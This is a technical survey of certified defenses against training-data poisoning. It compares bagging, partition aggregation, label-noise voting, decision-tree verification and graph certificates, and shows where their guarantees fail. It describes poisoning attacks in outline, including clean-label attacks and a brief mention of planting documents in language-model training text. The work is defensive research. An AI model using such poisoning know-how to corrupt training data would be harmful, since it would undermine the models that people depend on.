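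Free replacement does not include deletion, and the two attacks can have different effects. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025), which computes a range containing every set of parameters an attacker could cause, says that replacement generalizes both bounded changes and removal. But its formula requires the attacker to add exactly as many points as they remove. The closest an attacker can come to deleting a point is to replace it with one that the model already fits perfectly, so that its gradient is zero. In a minibatch of 20, the step is then the sum of the other 19 gradients divided by 20. If the point were deleted, the divisor would be 19 and the step about 5% longer. A deletion can also move later points into different minibatches.

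Inserting a point can affect training much more than replacing one. In the Iris experiment, 80 points fill exactly four minibatches of 20. Suppose an attacker adds an 81st point at the end, and the training software keeps incomplete minibatches, as many programs do. Every pass through the data then has a fifth step, and the attacker's point alone determines its direction. A replaced point contributes only a twentieth of one step per pass. No certificate for replacements covers this training run, because such certificates cover only datasets of 80 points, which produce four steps per pass.

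### Padding the dataset with dummy points

A defender might try to fix this by turning insertions and deletions into replacements. The defender pads the dataset with identical dummy points up to a fixed size N, chosen to be larger than the dataset will ever need to be. Inserting a point then means replacing a dummy, and deleting a point means replacing it with a dummy, so the padded dataset always has N points.

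The counting works. If the attacker adds i points and removes d, added points overwrite removed ones, just as in the edit count, and dummies make up the difference. Therefore,

replacements in the padded dataset = max(i, d) = edit count of the real one.

For example, give the five training emails eight places, three of them dummies. An attacker who replaces C by (0, genuine) and inserts (5, spam) alters two places, and the edit count is also 2. A replacement-count radius for the padded data is thus an edit-count radius for the real data, provided that four conditions hold:

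1. **The defender fixes N in advance.** If N were always the size of the collected data plus 1,000, an insertion would change N as well.
2. **There is enough room.** To cover r insertions, at least r places must be empty.
3. **The other points keep their places**, unless the proof ignores order. If the defender sorts the data after collecting it, one insertion can shift thousands of points, and each of them counts as a replacement.
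4. **The certificate allows free replacement**, including of the label, because the attacker chooses what to put in place of a dummy.

Bagging can meet all four conditions. The defender draws subsamples from the N places, discards any dummies and trains on the rest. The proof holds for any learning algorithm, including one that ignores dummies. With 60,000 MNIST images, 1,000 dummies, k = 100 and a gap of 0.8, the formula for modifications gives a radius of 310, but the subsamples then contain only about 98 real images on average. Raising k to 102 restores the average to about 100 and lowers the radius to 304. Jia and colleagues' direct proof gives an edit-count radius of 305 without padding, so padding doesn't improve the result for plain bagging. It does show that Rose and Oprea's replacement certificate for bagging can be extended to insertions and deletions with almost no reduction in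 the radius. Their proof that nobody can certify a larger radius assumes that all records are distinct, so it doesn't cover identical dummies, but the certificate remains valid.

For gradient-based training, padding changes the training procedure. Each minibatch needs some empty places that contribute a gradient of zero, and the step must always be the sum of the gradients divided by the total number of places, full or empty. An inserted point then fills an empty place and can't create an extra step. If 18 of 20 places are full, each step is 10% shorter than usual, which a higher learning rate can offset. The formulation in *Exact Certification* already divides by a fixed minibatch size and replaces one gradient with another, so it would need few changes. However, the padding would add places to the solver's problem, and the solver is already hard to run with 100 points. The result would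 also apply only to the padded procedure, so existing certificates for ordinary training still wouldn't cover insertions.

Padding fails when the certificate limits distance. The best dummy for RAB is a uniformly gray image, because its maximum distance from any other image, 14, is the smallest possible. But the limit for a unanimous vote was 1.23, so the certificate doesn't cover one insertion, and it would also require the new point to have the dummy's label. To cover an insertion, BagFlip would have to allow changes to every feature and the label, and Rose and Oprea's method would need an ε_f of 14. Both methods apply the same limit to all altered points, so they would then treat every small modification as an arbitrary replacement and lose the advantage of limiting distance.

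## What does a label-flip certificate leave open?

Certificates that cover only label flips can have much larger radii than those that cover other changes to the training data. Levine and Feizi's best median radius on CIFAR-10 is 392 label flips, compared with nine insertions or deletions. Much of that gain comes from assuming that the features are unchanged, so the guarantee no longer holds if even one image is altered.

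### Voting over random labels

Rosenfeld and colleagues protect labels by adding noise to them. The defender flips each training label independently with probability q, trains a classifier on the result and records its prediction for the test input. The final prediction is the one that wins the vote over all possible outcomes of the noise. With two classes and a winning share of p, the certified radius is

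r = ⌊−ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q)·ln((1 − q)/q))⌋.

The denominator reflects how much one flip by the attacker changes the distribution of noisy labels. As q approaches one half, the noise hides the attacker's flips better. With p = 0.9, the radius rises from 1 at q = 0.3 to 102 at q = 0.475. A slower combinatorial calculation certifies about twice as many flips for the same vote.

More noise also makes the classifiers less accurate. On MNIST-1-7, raising q from 0.3 to 0.475 lowers certified accuracy at one flip from 94.0% to 72.9%, though it raises certified accuracy at 2,000 flips from 40.9% to 63.8%. A classifier that always gave the same answer would score about 50% at any number of flips.

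Certifying hundreds of flips takes an almost unanimous vote. With q = 0.3, the formula gives a radius of 500 only if the losing class has a share of less than about 10⁻¹⁴⁸. No realistic sample of trained classifiers could establish that, so Rosenfeld and colleagues chose a classifier simple enough to bound the vote by calculation. They fit the labels, coded as 0 and 1, by least squares. The score of a test input is then a weighted sum of the training labels,

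score = α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … + αₙyₙ,

and the classifier predicts 1 if the score is at least one half. The weights depend on the features but not on the labels, so the defender computes them once. Under label noise the score is a sum of independent random terms, and the Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for such sums, limits the probability that it falls on the wrong side of one half. This doesn't give the exact vote, but any error is on the safe side. Because the method involves no sampling, the certificate also has no error probability.

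Least squares works poorly on raw pixels, so the classifier needs features from a neural network, and training that network on poisoned labels could spoil those features. For MNIST-1-7, Rosenfeld and colleagues trained the network on the other eight digits. For CIFAR-10, they used SimCLR, which learns without labels by training a network to match two altered versions of the same image. With q = 0.12, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 50% at 175 flips.

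They also attacked an undefended network on Dogfish. For more than 99% of test images, 23 or fewer flips were enough to cause an error. Their defense certified 81.3% of test images against 23 flips.

### Every image, but only some of the labels

SS-DPA, Levine and Feizi's defense against label flips, also uses features learned without labels, but it replaces the noise with partition aggregation. The defender sorts the training images by their pixel values and assigns them in turn to k parts. Each base classifier trains on all the images but only its own part's labels. A label flip doesn't change the order, so it affects one part and can change only one vote. The radius follows from the votes by the same formula as in DPA.

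Training k networks on all the images would take a long time, so Levine and Feizi learn the features once and reuse them for every part. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, they use SimCLR and train a linear classifier for each part. On MNIST, they use RotNet, which learns by predicting how far an image has been rotated.

| Dataset | DPA median, insertions or deletions | SS-DPA median, label flips | DPA accuracy without attack | SS-DPA accuracy without attack |
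|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 509 (3,000 parts) | 645 (3,000 parts) | 93.36% | 93.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 (50 parts) | 392 (1,000 parts) | 70.16% | 89.02% |
| GTSRB | 20 (50 parts) | 176 (400 parts) | 89.20% | 95.80% |

The medians measure different attacks, but the difference in counting doesn't explain the gap, because DPA's medians also hold for label flips. Sorting the images explains little of it. When Levine and Feizi assigned images to parts by a hash instead in SS-DPA, the medians were 606, 387 and 174.

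Giving the base classifiers features from all the images matters much more. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, each base classifier has about 50 labels. Classifiers trained only on their own 50 images were right 23.20% of the time, and those that used features from all 50,000 images were right 75.83% of the time. The networks also differed, which may explain some of the gap. Because the base classifiers stay accurate with so few labels, SS-DPA can use 1,000 parts instead of 50, which raises the largest possible radius from 25 to 500. On MNIST, the shared features raised base accuracy only from 49.54% to 57.65%, and the median rose much less.

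### One label per classifier

Levine and Feizi tested an extreme version of the idea on MNIST-1-7, which has 13,007 training images. They divided the images into two clusters without using the labels, by assigning each image to the nearer of two average images. They then gave each of 13,007 base classifiers a single label. Each classifier predicts that label if the test image is in the same cluster as its labeled image, and the other label if not.

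The resulting vote classifies 95.5% of test images correctly, and each of those predictions is certified against 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of the labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues' best certified accuracy on the same task was below 70% at 2,000 flips.

The labels are needed only to determine which cluster contains the 1s. A radius of 5,952 means that 12,456 labels support one answer and 551 support the other. After 5,952 flips the vote is 6,504 to 6,503, and one more flip reverses it.

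The images determine everything else, including the boundary between the clusters. If an attacker alters enough images to move that boundary past a test image while the training images stay in their clusters, all 13,007 votes for that test image reverse without any label being flipped.

### Where the proof fails

Levine and Feizi's proof for SS-DPA starts from the fact that the clean and poisoned datasets contain the same images. Every image therefore keeps its place in the sorted order, and every base classifier receives the same unlabeled data as before, so a classifier can vote differently only if its own training labels have changed.

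Changing one pixel of one training image breaks the proof's assumption that the unlabeled data stays the same. Every base classifier uses that data, so the proof must allow for every vote changing, even when the original vote was unanimous. The certified radius for altered images is therefore zero, however large the radius for label flips.

An inserted image has the same effect, and it also shifts the sorted positions. If it lands in the middle of the 60,000 MNIST images, about 30,000 of them move to the next part. A hash would keep them in place, but it wouldn't restore the shared data:

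| Change to MNIST with 3,000 parts | Old images that switch parts | Classifiers with different unlabeled data | Votes at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label flipped | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One image altered, order unchanged | 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| One image inserted in the middle | about 30,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| The same insertion, parts assigned by a hash | 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

In practice, one altered pixel would probably change the learned features very little, and most votes would stay the same. But the theorem holds for any semi-supervised learner (one that combines labeled and unlabeled data), including an artificial one that changes its answer whenever a particular image is present. With that learner, inserting one image changes every vote. Proving a positive radius for altered or inserted images would require using some knowledge of how the learner works.

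Rosenfeld and colleagues' certificate has a similar gap. Its proof compares two lists of labels while keeping the weights α fixed, but those weights depend on the features of all the training points.

For example, suppose a spam filter's only feature is the number of links in an email, and the filter uses ordinary least squares without a constant term, with spam coded as 1. The training data contains 100 spam emails with one link each and some genuine emails with none. For a new email with one link, each spam email has a weight of 1/100, so the score is 1. Without noise, it takes 51 flips to push the score below one half. With noise of q = 0.3, at least 99.98% of the vote is for "spam", but the certificate covers only ten flips.

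Now the attacker edits one spam email to contain 20 links and leaves its label unchanged. The edited email has a weight of 20/499, and the weights of the other 99 fall to 1/499 each. Even if all 100 labels are 1, the score is only 119/499, or about 0.24, so every noisy classifier now predicts "genuine".

The edited email is still spam and has the label "spam", which makes this a clean-label attack. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that their defense covers such attacks, because making an image's features disagree with its label is equivalent to making the label disagree with the features. The example contradicts this, since one edit overturned a prediction that no ten label flips could change. Their theorem applies only to changes in the labels, so it doesn't support the broader claim.

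### Attacks without false labels

Clean-label attacks also work on neural networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues cite successful attacks by Shafahi and colleagues (2018) and Zhu and colleagues (2019), in which the attacker adds subtly altered images that appear to have the right labels. Checking every label would not reveal such an attack. Its size in label flips is zero, but the certificate does not cover it because the attacker has altered the images.

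Attackers can also poison training data that has no class labels, as Souly and colleagues did by planting 250 documents in the training text of language models. Learning without labels therefore gives no protection in itself, though SimCLR and RotNet may be easier or harder to poison than language models because they learn from images in a different way.

Tampering with the content of large datasets can also be cheap. Carlini and colleagues showed that $60 would have been enough to poison several widely used web-scale datasets, according to *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024).

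### How many flips it takes to change a vote

Newer certificates give a more precise guarantee against label flips, but they still assume that the attacker hasn't changed the features. Mohgaonkar and colleagues work out how many flips it takes to move each vote to each other class, then use those counts to find the fewest flips that would change the outcome.

The 8–2 vote that illustrated DPA had a radius of 3 because the attacker had to move four votes and the proof assumed that a single flip could move a vote. If each of the eight winning votes takes five flips to move, the attacker needs 20 flips and the radius is 19.

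The kernel methods used as base classifiers compare the test image with every training image. In the simplest two-class version, each training label counts as a vote weighted by the similarity between its image and the test image. The attacker's best strategy is to flip labels one at a time, starting with the one that contributes most to the current prediction, until the prediction changes.

With this method, using more parts can weaken the guarantee. The median guarantee on CIFAR-10 fell from 219 flips with ten parts to 173 with 1,000. On MNIST it fell from 356 flips with 12 parts to 82 with 1,200. For a single model trained on all of CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues obtained useful certificates for up to 1,000 flips, whereas SS-DPA with 1,000 parts can't certify against more than 500.

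Their experiments use Levine and Feizi's pretrained features, and altering a training image also changes the similarities between images, so the exact results apply only to label flips. These results also describe infinitely wide networks, which real networks only approximate.

### Labels in a graph

The same kind of kernel makes exact certificates possible for graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph by their features and connections. Sabanayagam and colleagues write the attacker's choice of labels and the resulting trained model as one optimization problem. Each labeled node adds three yes-or-no variables, and the solving time can grow exponentially with the number of variables. The method therefore suits graphs with few labels, and in practice it can handle citation networks up to about the size of Cora-ML and Citeseer.

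When few nodes are labeled, a small percentage can be a single flip. The two-class version of Cora-ML has 20 labeled nodes, so a budget of 5% allows one flip. At that budget, certified accuracy was 79.1% for APPNP, the most robust network, and 52.8% for another graph network, GraphSAGE. It was 22.7% for a plain network that ignores the connections between nodes. With four flips, none of the networks had any predictions that could be certified individually.

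Fewer predictions change if the attacker has to choose one set of flips for all the test nodes. Under this restriction, four flips left more than 40% of predictions unchanged for each of the networks that Sabanayagam and colleagues compared in detail. For one standard graph network, a fifth flip did not reduce the share of unchanged predictions any further. They found similar plateaus on several datasets but could not fully explain them.

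All these figures assume that the node features and connections are intact. Gosch and colleagues make this kind of assumption explicit by dividing the data into a trusted part and a part the attacker may alter. Each base classifier can use all the trusted data but only its own share of the rest. If the attacker can only flip labels, the connections are trusted, and each base classifier can spread its few labels through the whole graph.

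If the attacker can also change connections, the defender must divide those among the parts too. On Cora-ML, using more than about 50 parts leaves almost no connections in each. Without further measures, a graph network then does no better than a plain network that ignores connections, which attacks on connections can't affect. Gosch and colleagues therefore generate extra connections within each part. Even their combined certificate still treats the node features as trusted.

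### Finding the smallest label attack

*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* studies the problem of finding the smallest number of label flips that allows some linear classifier to fit all the training labels and also give a test point the label the attacker wants. It proves that this problem is NP-complete, so a proposed attack is easy to check, but no efficient method for finding the smallest one exists unless P = NP.

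The proof translates a known hard problem, vertex cover, into labels. In vertex cover, the task is to choose as few nodes of a graph as possible so that every connection has at least one chosen end. The translation uses one coordinate per node and one extra coordinate:

- Each node becomes a training point with a 1 in its own coordinate and the label −1.
- Each connection becomes a training point with a 1 in the coordinates of both its ends and in the extra coordinate, and the label +1.
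- The test point has a 1 only in the extra coordinate, and the attacker wants it to be labeled −1.

Suppose first that the classifier has no constant term. The extra coordinate must have a negative weight. A connection can still have the label +1 only if at least one of its ends has a positive weight, which requires that node's label to have been flipped to +1. The flipped nodes therefore form a vertex cover. (Flipping a connection's label never helps, because flipping the label of one of its ends also takes one flip.) For a triangle, the smallest attack is two flips.

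However, the paper allows a constant term, which the proof overlooks. With a weight of 1 on every coordinate and a constant of −2, a classifier gives every node −1, every connection +1 and the test point −1, so no flips are needed for any graph. One way to repair the proof is to add copies of an all-zero point labeled +1, using more copies than there are nodes. The constant then can't be negative unless the attacker flips every copy, which takes more flips than flipping all the nodes, so the theorem still holds.

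The exact minimum is hard to find, so the paper computes bounds. For the lower bound, it divides the data into parts, finds the smallest attack on each and adds up their sizes. Any relabeling that works for the whole dataset also works within each part, so the sum can't exceed the true minimum. For the upper bound, it adds many copies of the test point with the attacker's label, trains a classifier and counts how many of the original labels that classifier gets wrong.

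The gap between the bounds is often wide. On a set of 1,404 handwritten 0s and 4s, the average lower bound was 0.03 flips and the average upper bound was 10.8. On 80,136 census records, the averages were 87 and 2,542. For one test image of a handwritten 0, changing two labels was enough to allow the answer 4.

Even the exact minimum number of flips would not be a certified radius for a particular learner, because an attacker may need far fewer. The definition requires a classifier that fits every training label, but real learners tolerate errors. If the data contains the same email twice with opposite labels, one label must be flipped before a perfect fit is possible. On 6,920 film-review sentences, the average upper bound was 1,758 flips. An older method that relies on knowing how the victim trains its classifier flipped 67 labels on average, and retraining then produced the attacker's label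 about 61% of the time.

### When features can be trusted

*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers* studies attackers who can change only labels because changing features is often difficult, while label errors are common, especially when labels come from outside sources. Suppose a hospital sends copies of its scans to outside annotators and attaches the labels they return to the originals. The annotators can't alter, add or remove a scan in the training data, so the assumption behind SS-DPA holds. A missing label also affects only one part, as long as the hospital keeps the unlabeled scan in the shared data and in the sorted order.

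The radius counts labels, however, and one dishonest annotator may supply hundreds. SS-DPA's median radius of 392 on CIFAR-10 is 0.8% of the labels, so an annotator who labeled 500 randomly chosen images could exceed it. The defender can reduce this risk by giving each annotator whole parts to label. If 100 annotators label ten of the 1,000 parts each, one annotator can change at most ten votes, and a radius of 392 covers 39 dishonest annotators.

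A spam filter fits the assumption less well because the users who flag messages can also send them, so an attacker can insert emails as well as change labels. Images and captions from the web also fit it less well, because whoever controls a page can usually change both.

The defender can still benefit from good features in such cases by learning them from separate data that the attacker can't reach. DPA's guarantee applies if the feature extractor stays fixed, a hash of each point's content assigns it to a part, and each base classifier uses only its own part. With features as good as those in Levine and Feizi's CIFAR-10 experiment, where the hashed version certified a median of 387 label flips, the defense would also certify a median of 387 insertions or deletions, or 193 arbitrary modifications. Rosenfeld and colleagues learned their MNIST-1-7 features from separate data, the other eight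 digits. The guarantee then depends on the separate data being clean, which is hard to ensure if it comes from the web.

A defense can also allow for small changes to the features. In Rose and Oprea's framework, an attack that changes only labels is the special case in which the limit on feature changes is zero. The defender can set the amount of noise separately for features and labels, and certify a positive limit for both. BagFlip's noise is less flexible because it uses the same flipping probability for features and labels. Neither method covers insertions.

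## Is the distance measured from the clean data or from the data the defender holds?

Most papers start from a clean dataset and prove that an attacker who changes it slightly can't change a prediction. That suits a benchmark such as MNIST, which researchers assume nobody has poisoned. But if a defender has gathered emails or web pages, any attack has already happened. The defender doesn't know the clean dataset and wants to know whether a model trained on it would have made the same prediction.

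Let D be the clean dataset and D′ the held one. The two questions are:

- Starting from D, does every D′ that an attacker could produce give the same prediction as D?
- Starting from D′, does every D that an attacker could have started from give the same prediction as D′?

In the second case the votes also have to come from D′, because the defender can't train anything on D.

### When the same proof answers both

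If the distance from D to D′ always equals the distance from D′ to D, a ball of radius r around the defender's data D′ contains every clean dataset that an attack of size r could have started from. A theorem that holds for any starting dataset then applies to D′ unchanged. The symmetric difference, the edit count, the replacement count and the number of label flips are all symmetric in this way.

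Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *PECAN*, prove the equivalence for backdoor attacks, in which the attacker alters both the training data and the test input. PECAN splits the data into parts as DPA does. It then uses an existing verification method to check whether each base classifier's vote withstands every permitted change to the test input, and the proof treats classifiers that fail the check as if the attacker controlled them. If N₁ classifiers pass and vote for the winner, N₂ pass and vote for the runner-up, and N₃ fail, the radius in symmetric difference is

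⌊(N₁ − N₂ − N₃ − t)/2⌋,

where t is 1 if the winner would lose a tie and 0 otherwise. With counts of 7, 2 and 1 and a winner that wins ties, the radius is 2.

The paper's Theorem 4.1 starts from a clean dataset and a clean input. Theorem 4.2 starts from the dataset D′ and input x′ that the defender holds, either of which may be poisoned. It guarantees that the prediction is the same for every clean dataset D and clean input x that the attacker could have changed into D′ and x′ within the stated limits. The limits on the input must also be symmetric. If an attacker could only darken pixels, for example, the defender would have to check all the lighter versions of the image.

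Zhang and colleagues also tested PECAN on data they had poisoned. PECAN cut the average success rate of BadNets, an attack that adds a small patch to images, from 90.24% to 0.67%. They count a prediction as an abstention if its radius is too small for the amount of poison, so an attack succeeds only if it causes a wrong prediction that the defender would have trusted.

Zhang and colleagues had already called the two views equivalent in their BagFlip paper, because undoing the attack they consider there means changing the same features of the same points again. They use the view that starts from clean data. Ghitu and Wicker likewise point out that partition aggregation doesn't require the training data to be clean.

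The defender has to fix the procedure in advance. If the number of parts depended on the data the defender holds, the clean data might have led to a different number, and the theorem doesn't compare ensembles with different numbers of parts.

### An attack can shrink the radius the defender sees

Measuring from the clean data and measuring from the data the defender holds can use the same proof but give different radii, because the attack may have changed the votes. In the 8–2 vote among ten parts, where the winner also wins ties, the radius from the clean data is 3. If an attacker inserts two points and flips two votes, the vote becomes 6–4. The prediction is unchanged, but the radius from the defender's data is only 1, so the defender can't rule out that two insertions changed the prediction.

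Under DPA, an attack of size a lowers the radius by at most a. A prediction with a radius of ρ on the clean data therefore keeps a radius of at least ρ − a, which is guaranteed to cover the attack only if a is at most ρ/2. Levine and Feizi's median radius on CIFAR-10 was 9. After any four insertions, at least half of the test images would still have the right label and a radius of 5 or more. After five insertions, the guaranteed radius is only 4, which is smaller than the attack. Someone who wants to certify predictions after an attack of size r therefore needs the published certified accuracy at 2r.

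### Insertions and deletions trade places

When an attack is one-sided, meaning it only inserts or only deletes points, it matters which dataset the distance is measured from. If the attacker only inserted points, the clean dataset is the defender's dataset with some points removed, so the defender needs a certificate against deletions. Likewise, a deletion-only attack calls for a certificate against insertions. Gao and colleagues allow for this by letting the distance between datasets be asymmetric.

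For bagging the difference is large. Take the earlier example of 60,000 images, subsamples of 100 and a gap of 0.8, but with the gap measured on the held data:

| What the attacker did | How to get back to the clean data | Certificate that applies | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only inserted | Delete points | Deletion | 957 |
| Only deleted | Insert points | Insertion | 353 |
| Only modified | Modify points | Modification | 305 |
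| Any mix | Any mix | Edit count | 305 |

The figure for an attacker who only inserted points is thus 957, not 353. Jia and colleagues' theorem supports this, although they describe its starting dataset as clean, because the proof works for any starting dataset. Putting the held data in that role, with n = 60,000 points, makes the clean dataset the other one, with n − r points. Their condition then reduces to

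1 − (1 − r/n)¹⁰⁰ < 0.8,

which holds up to r = 957.

A direct count gives the same answer. If 957 of the images are fake, only 20.03% of the possible subsamples avoid all of them, and these are exactly the subsamples of the clean data. Suppose the winner has 90% of the vote on the held data and the runner-up has 10%. At worst, every subsample that contains a fake image voted for the winner. Removing those votes leaves the winner with 10.03% of the original vote and the runner-up with 10%, so the clean data still gives the same prediction. With 958 fake images, the winner could fall slightly below 10%.

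However, 957 doesn't mean that bagging withstands almost three times as many insertions as the clean-data figure suggests. The gap of 0.8 is now what remains after the attack. If the clean data had a gap of 0.8, then 353 insertions could reduce it to about 0.001, and the defender would be unable to certify anything. Combining the two calculations shows when the defender is sure to be able to certify against the attack that took place:

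r < n·((1 + Δ/2)^(1/k) − 1),

where n and Δ are the size and the gap of the clean dataset. For these settings, the limit is 202 insertions.

### Every dataset the attacker could have started from

Some certificates are built from the held data in the first place. Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, assume that an attacker has contributed up to n points to the training data, and that nobody knows which. In the notation used here, the possible clean datasets are

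{D ⊆ D′ : |D′ \ D| ≤ n},

which means the held dataset and every dataset that results from removing up to n of its points.

A decision tree puts an input through a series of yes-or-no tests and predicts the most common label on the branch it reaches. One example in the paper has 13 points, each with a number and a color, and a tree with a single test. There are 92 ways to remove up to two points. Antidote, the paper's tool, works with ranges that cover all of them instead of training 92 trees. The best test remains "at most 10" whichever points are removed. Nine of the original points pass it, seven white and two black, so the share of white points on that branch stays between 5/7 and 1. Every one of the 92 trees would therefore classify an input of 5 as white.

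Drews and colleagues applied this to MNIST-1-7, using trees with up to two tests in a row. For 38 of 100 test digits, they proved that the prediction would be the same without the attacker's images if the attacker had added up to 64 of the 13,007 training images. Each proof covers more than 10¹⁷⁴ possible clean datasets. The other 62 digits may be robust too, because the method can fail to prove robustness when the ranges are too wide or a run exceeds the time or memory limit.

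Removing points is easier to analyze than adding them, because the defender already has every point that could be removed. Sosnin and colleagues say that machine unlearning, the removal of particular people's data from a model, also calls for guarantees about deleted points. A certificate against removal can therefore show both that up to n past insertions didn't affect a prediction and that up to n future deletion requests won't.

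Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees*, extend Antidote to other ways in which data can go wrong, whether through an attack or through social bias. They define three basic sets of possible clean datasets:

| Name | Problem with the held data | Possible clean datasets |
|---|---|---|
| MISS, limit m | Real points are missing | The held data plus up to m points of any kind |
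| FAKE, limit k | Some points are fake | The held data minus up to k points |
| FLIP, limit l | Some labels are wrong | The same features, with up to l labels changed |

A combined model allows adding missing points, then changing labels, then removing fake points. With m = k = r and no label changes, the possible resulting datasets are exactly those within edit count r of the held one.

The user can also restrict each problem to one group, and then even label flips go in only one direction. In the paper's hiring example, up to one Black applicant may have been wrongly rejected, so a possible clean dataset can change one Black applicant's rejection to an acceptance but can't change an acceptance to a rejection. Four of the five applicants with test scores above 3 were accepted. After correction, the share accepted is between 80% and 100%, so the tree still accepts a new Black applicant with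 a score of 7.

With up to 0.2% of labels wrong in any group, Meyer and colleagues certified 94.5% of test predictions on Drug Consumption, 70.2% on Adult Income and 47.8% on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. For Adult Income, 0.2% is about 65 of 32,561 records.

### Unchanged predictions and correct ones

These percentages include wrong predictions. The tree for Drug Consumption is 76% accurate, so at least 18% of the test inputs must have predictions that are certified but wrong. A certificate on the data the defender holds rules out a change caused by poison, but not a mistake that would also have occurred with the clean data.

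In *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022), Balcan, Blum and colleagues illustrate the difference with an algorithm that ignores its training data and always answers "negative". No attack on the data can change its predictions, so it satisfies Gao and colleagues' definition of a certifying learner for any budget, but it is wrong about every positive input.

Balcan and colleagues certify correctness instead, which requires a further assumption. Their learner outputs a label and a level η. The label is correct if the true rule belongs to a known class and the attacker has replaced at most a fraction η of the training points. Since the true rule makes no mistakes on the clean data, it makes mistakes on at most a fraction η of the data the defender holds. If every rule in the class that stays within this limit gives the test input the same label, that label must be correct.

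For example, suppose the true spam rule is "more than t links" for some unknown t. The defender holds three emails labeled genuine, with one, two and four links, and two labeled spam, with seven and nine. If the attacker replaced at most one email, the true rule disagrees with at most one of these five labels, so t is at least 2 and less than 9. An email with no links is then certainly genuine, and one with ten links is certainly spam. An email with five links could be either, even if nobody has touched the data, because t could be 4 or 6.

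The argument fails if no simple threshold separates genuine emails from spam. For such cases, Balcan and colleagues have a weaker result, which is that an attacker can cause errors only on emails that every low-error rule in the class would also misclassify.

### How many points might be poisoned?

Both kinds of guarantee require the defender to assume a limit, because the radius does not measure how many changes the attacker made. In the 8–2 example, an attacker who inserts eight points can turn the vote into 0–10 for the other class. The defender then sees a unanimous vote with a radius of 4. The certificate is valid, since no dataset within four changes gives a different answer, but the clean dataset is eight changes away.

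The limit therefore has to come from outside the training data, such as records of who could submit points and how many each person submitted. The defender also has to know which kinds of change were possible. The bagging radius of 957 assumes that nobody deleted or edited a stored image. If the attacker may have done so, the defender can use the edit-count radius of 305 or test a specific combination. For example, 600 insertions and 100 deletions use up 70% of the gap of 80%, so that attack does not change the prediction.

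For social bias, the assumption can be harder to justify. When Meyer and colleagues allowed 0.4% of COMPAS labels to be wrong in any group, they certified 50.4% of predictions for White women and none for Black people. When they assumed instead that the errors affected only White people with negative labels, the differences between groups nearly disappeared. The held data was the same in both cases and couldn't show which assumption was right.

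## How do results under one distance come to be read as covering another?

A paper can leave out the unit of a certified radius when it quotes the radius in an introduction, plots it beside another method's or converts it to a percentage. The papers discussed below define their distance correctly elsewhere, so these slips are easy to repair, but some of them affect which defense looks better.

### Two comparisons that convert first

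The PECAN paper by Zhang and colleagues shows how to avoid the problem. It measures changes to the training data by symmetric difference and illustrates this with an attacker who replaces one training example with another. The poisoned dataset is then at distance 2 from the original, not 1.

The same rule applies in the comparison of PECAN with BagFlip, whose certificates count modified examples. If the attacker has modified R% of the training set, a PECAN prediction counts as certified only if its radius is at least 2R% of the number of training points. On MNIST, 0.5% means 300 altered images, so PECAN needs a radius of 600. With 1,200 parts, the radius can't exceed 600, so the curve has to end at 0.5%. With 3,000 parts, it could continue to 1.25%. Without the factor of two, every PECAN curve would extend twice as far.

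This comparison puts PECAN at a disadvantage. The attacker may change only one feature of each altered example. BagFlip's proof uses that limit, while PECAN's guarantee for the training data covers any change to the example. PECAN still had significantly higher certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and EMBER.

Even in this paper, the wording is less precise than the formulas. According to the introduction, partitioning ensures that "a poisoned data item only affects a single partition". This is true of an inserted or deleted item, but a modified one can affect two. A reader who stopped at the introduction would underestimate how many partitions a modification can affect.

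Jia and colleagues had to make a different conversion to compare bagging with an extension of Rosenfeld and colleagues' method that randomly flips features as well as labels. The extension certifies a number F of altered features and labels across the whole training set, whereas bagging certifies a number of altered examples. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and one label, so an attacker who alters one example can make up to 785 changes. Jia and colleagues therefore converted F into ⌊F/785⌋ images. Covering 50 images requires an F of at least 39,250, and the extension's certified accuracy on MNIST-1-7 was zero at that level.

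The conversion is correct for an attacker who may rewrite whole images, but it leaves out the case in which the other certificate is strongest. If the attacker changes only one pixel per image, an F of 784 covers 784 images before conversion and none after it.

The result is also easy to misquote. In the introduction to their paper, Jia and colleagues say that Rosenfeld and colleagues' method has a certified accuracy of zero on MNIST-1-7 when the attacker poisons 100 examples. That figure is correct, but it is for the extended method against an attacker who can rewrite images. Against an attacker who can change only labels, Rosenfeld and colleagues' original method certified 63.8% of test images on the same task with 2,000 label flips.

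### Is bagging or partition aggregation stronger on MNIST?

In a footnote to the DPA paper, Levine and Feizi write that Jia and colleagues' certificates for bagging "are not as large, in median" as DPA's on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The footnote does not mention that the two papers use different units. DPA's radius is a symmetric difference and bagging's is an edit count. An insertion counts as one in both units, but a modification counts as two in the symmetric difference and one in the edit count, so DPA's median of 509 on MNIST covers 254 arbitrary modifications.

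The median can't be worked out from Jia and colleagues' main result on MNIST, a certified accuracy of 91.1% at 100 changes. But Zhang and colleagues reran bagging for the BagFlip paper and published figures for larger attacks. With subsamples of 100 images, they certified 90.83% of test images when the attacker modified 0.13% of the training set (78 images) and 85.45% at 0.27% (162 images). Linear interpolation gives about 89% at 100 images, close to Jia and colleagues' 91.1%.

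Percentages make the comparison especially misleading. DPA's median of 509 insertions or deletions is 0.85% of the training data, but its median in modified images is only 0.42%. In the rerun, bagging certifies about two thirds of test images at 0.5% modified images and none at 0.83%. A reader who compares DPA's 0.85% with bagging's 0.83% without checking the units could wrongly conclude that DPA wins easily.

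| | DPA, 3,000 parts | Bagging, subsamples of 80 | Bagging, subsamples of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images per base classifier | about 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Accuracy without attack | 93.36% | 93.58% | 94.54% |
| Certified accuracy, 300 modifications | below 50% | 71.11% | 66.84% |
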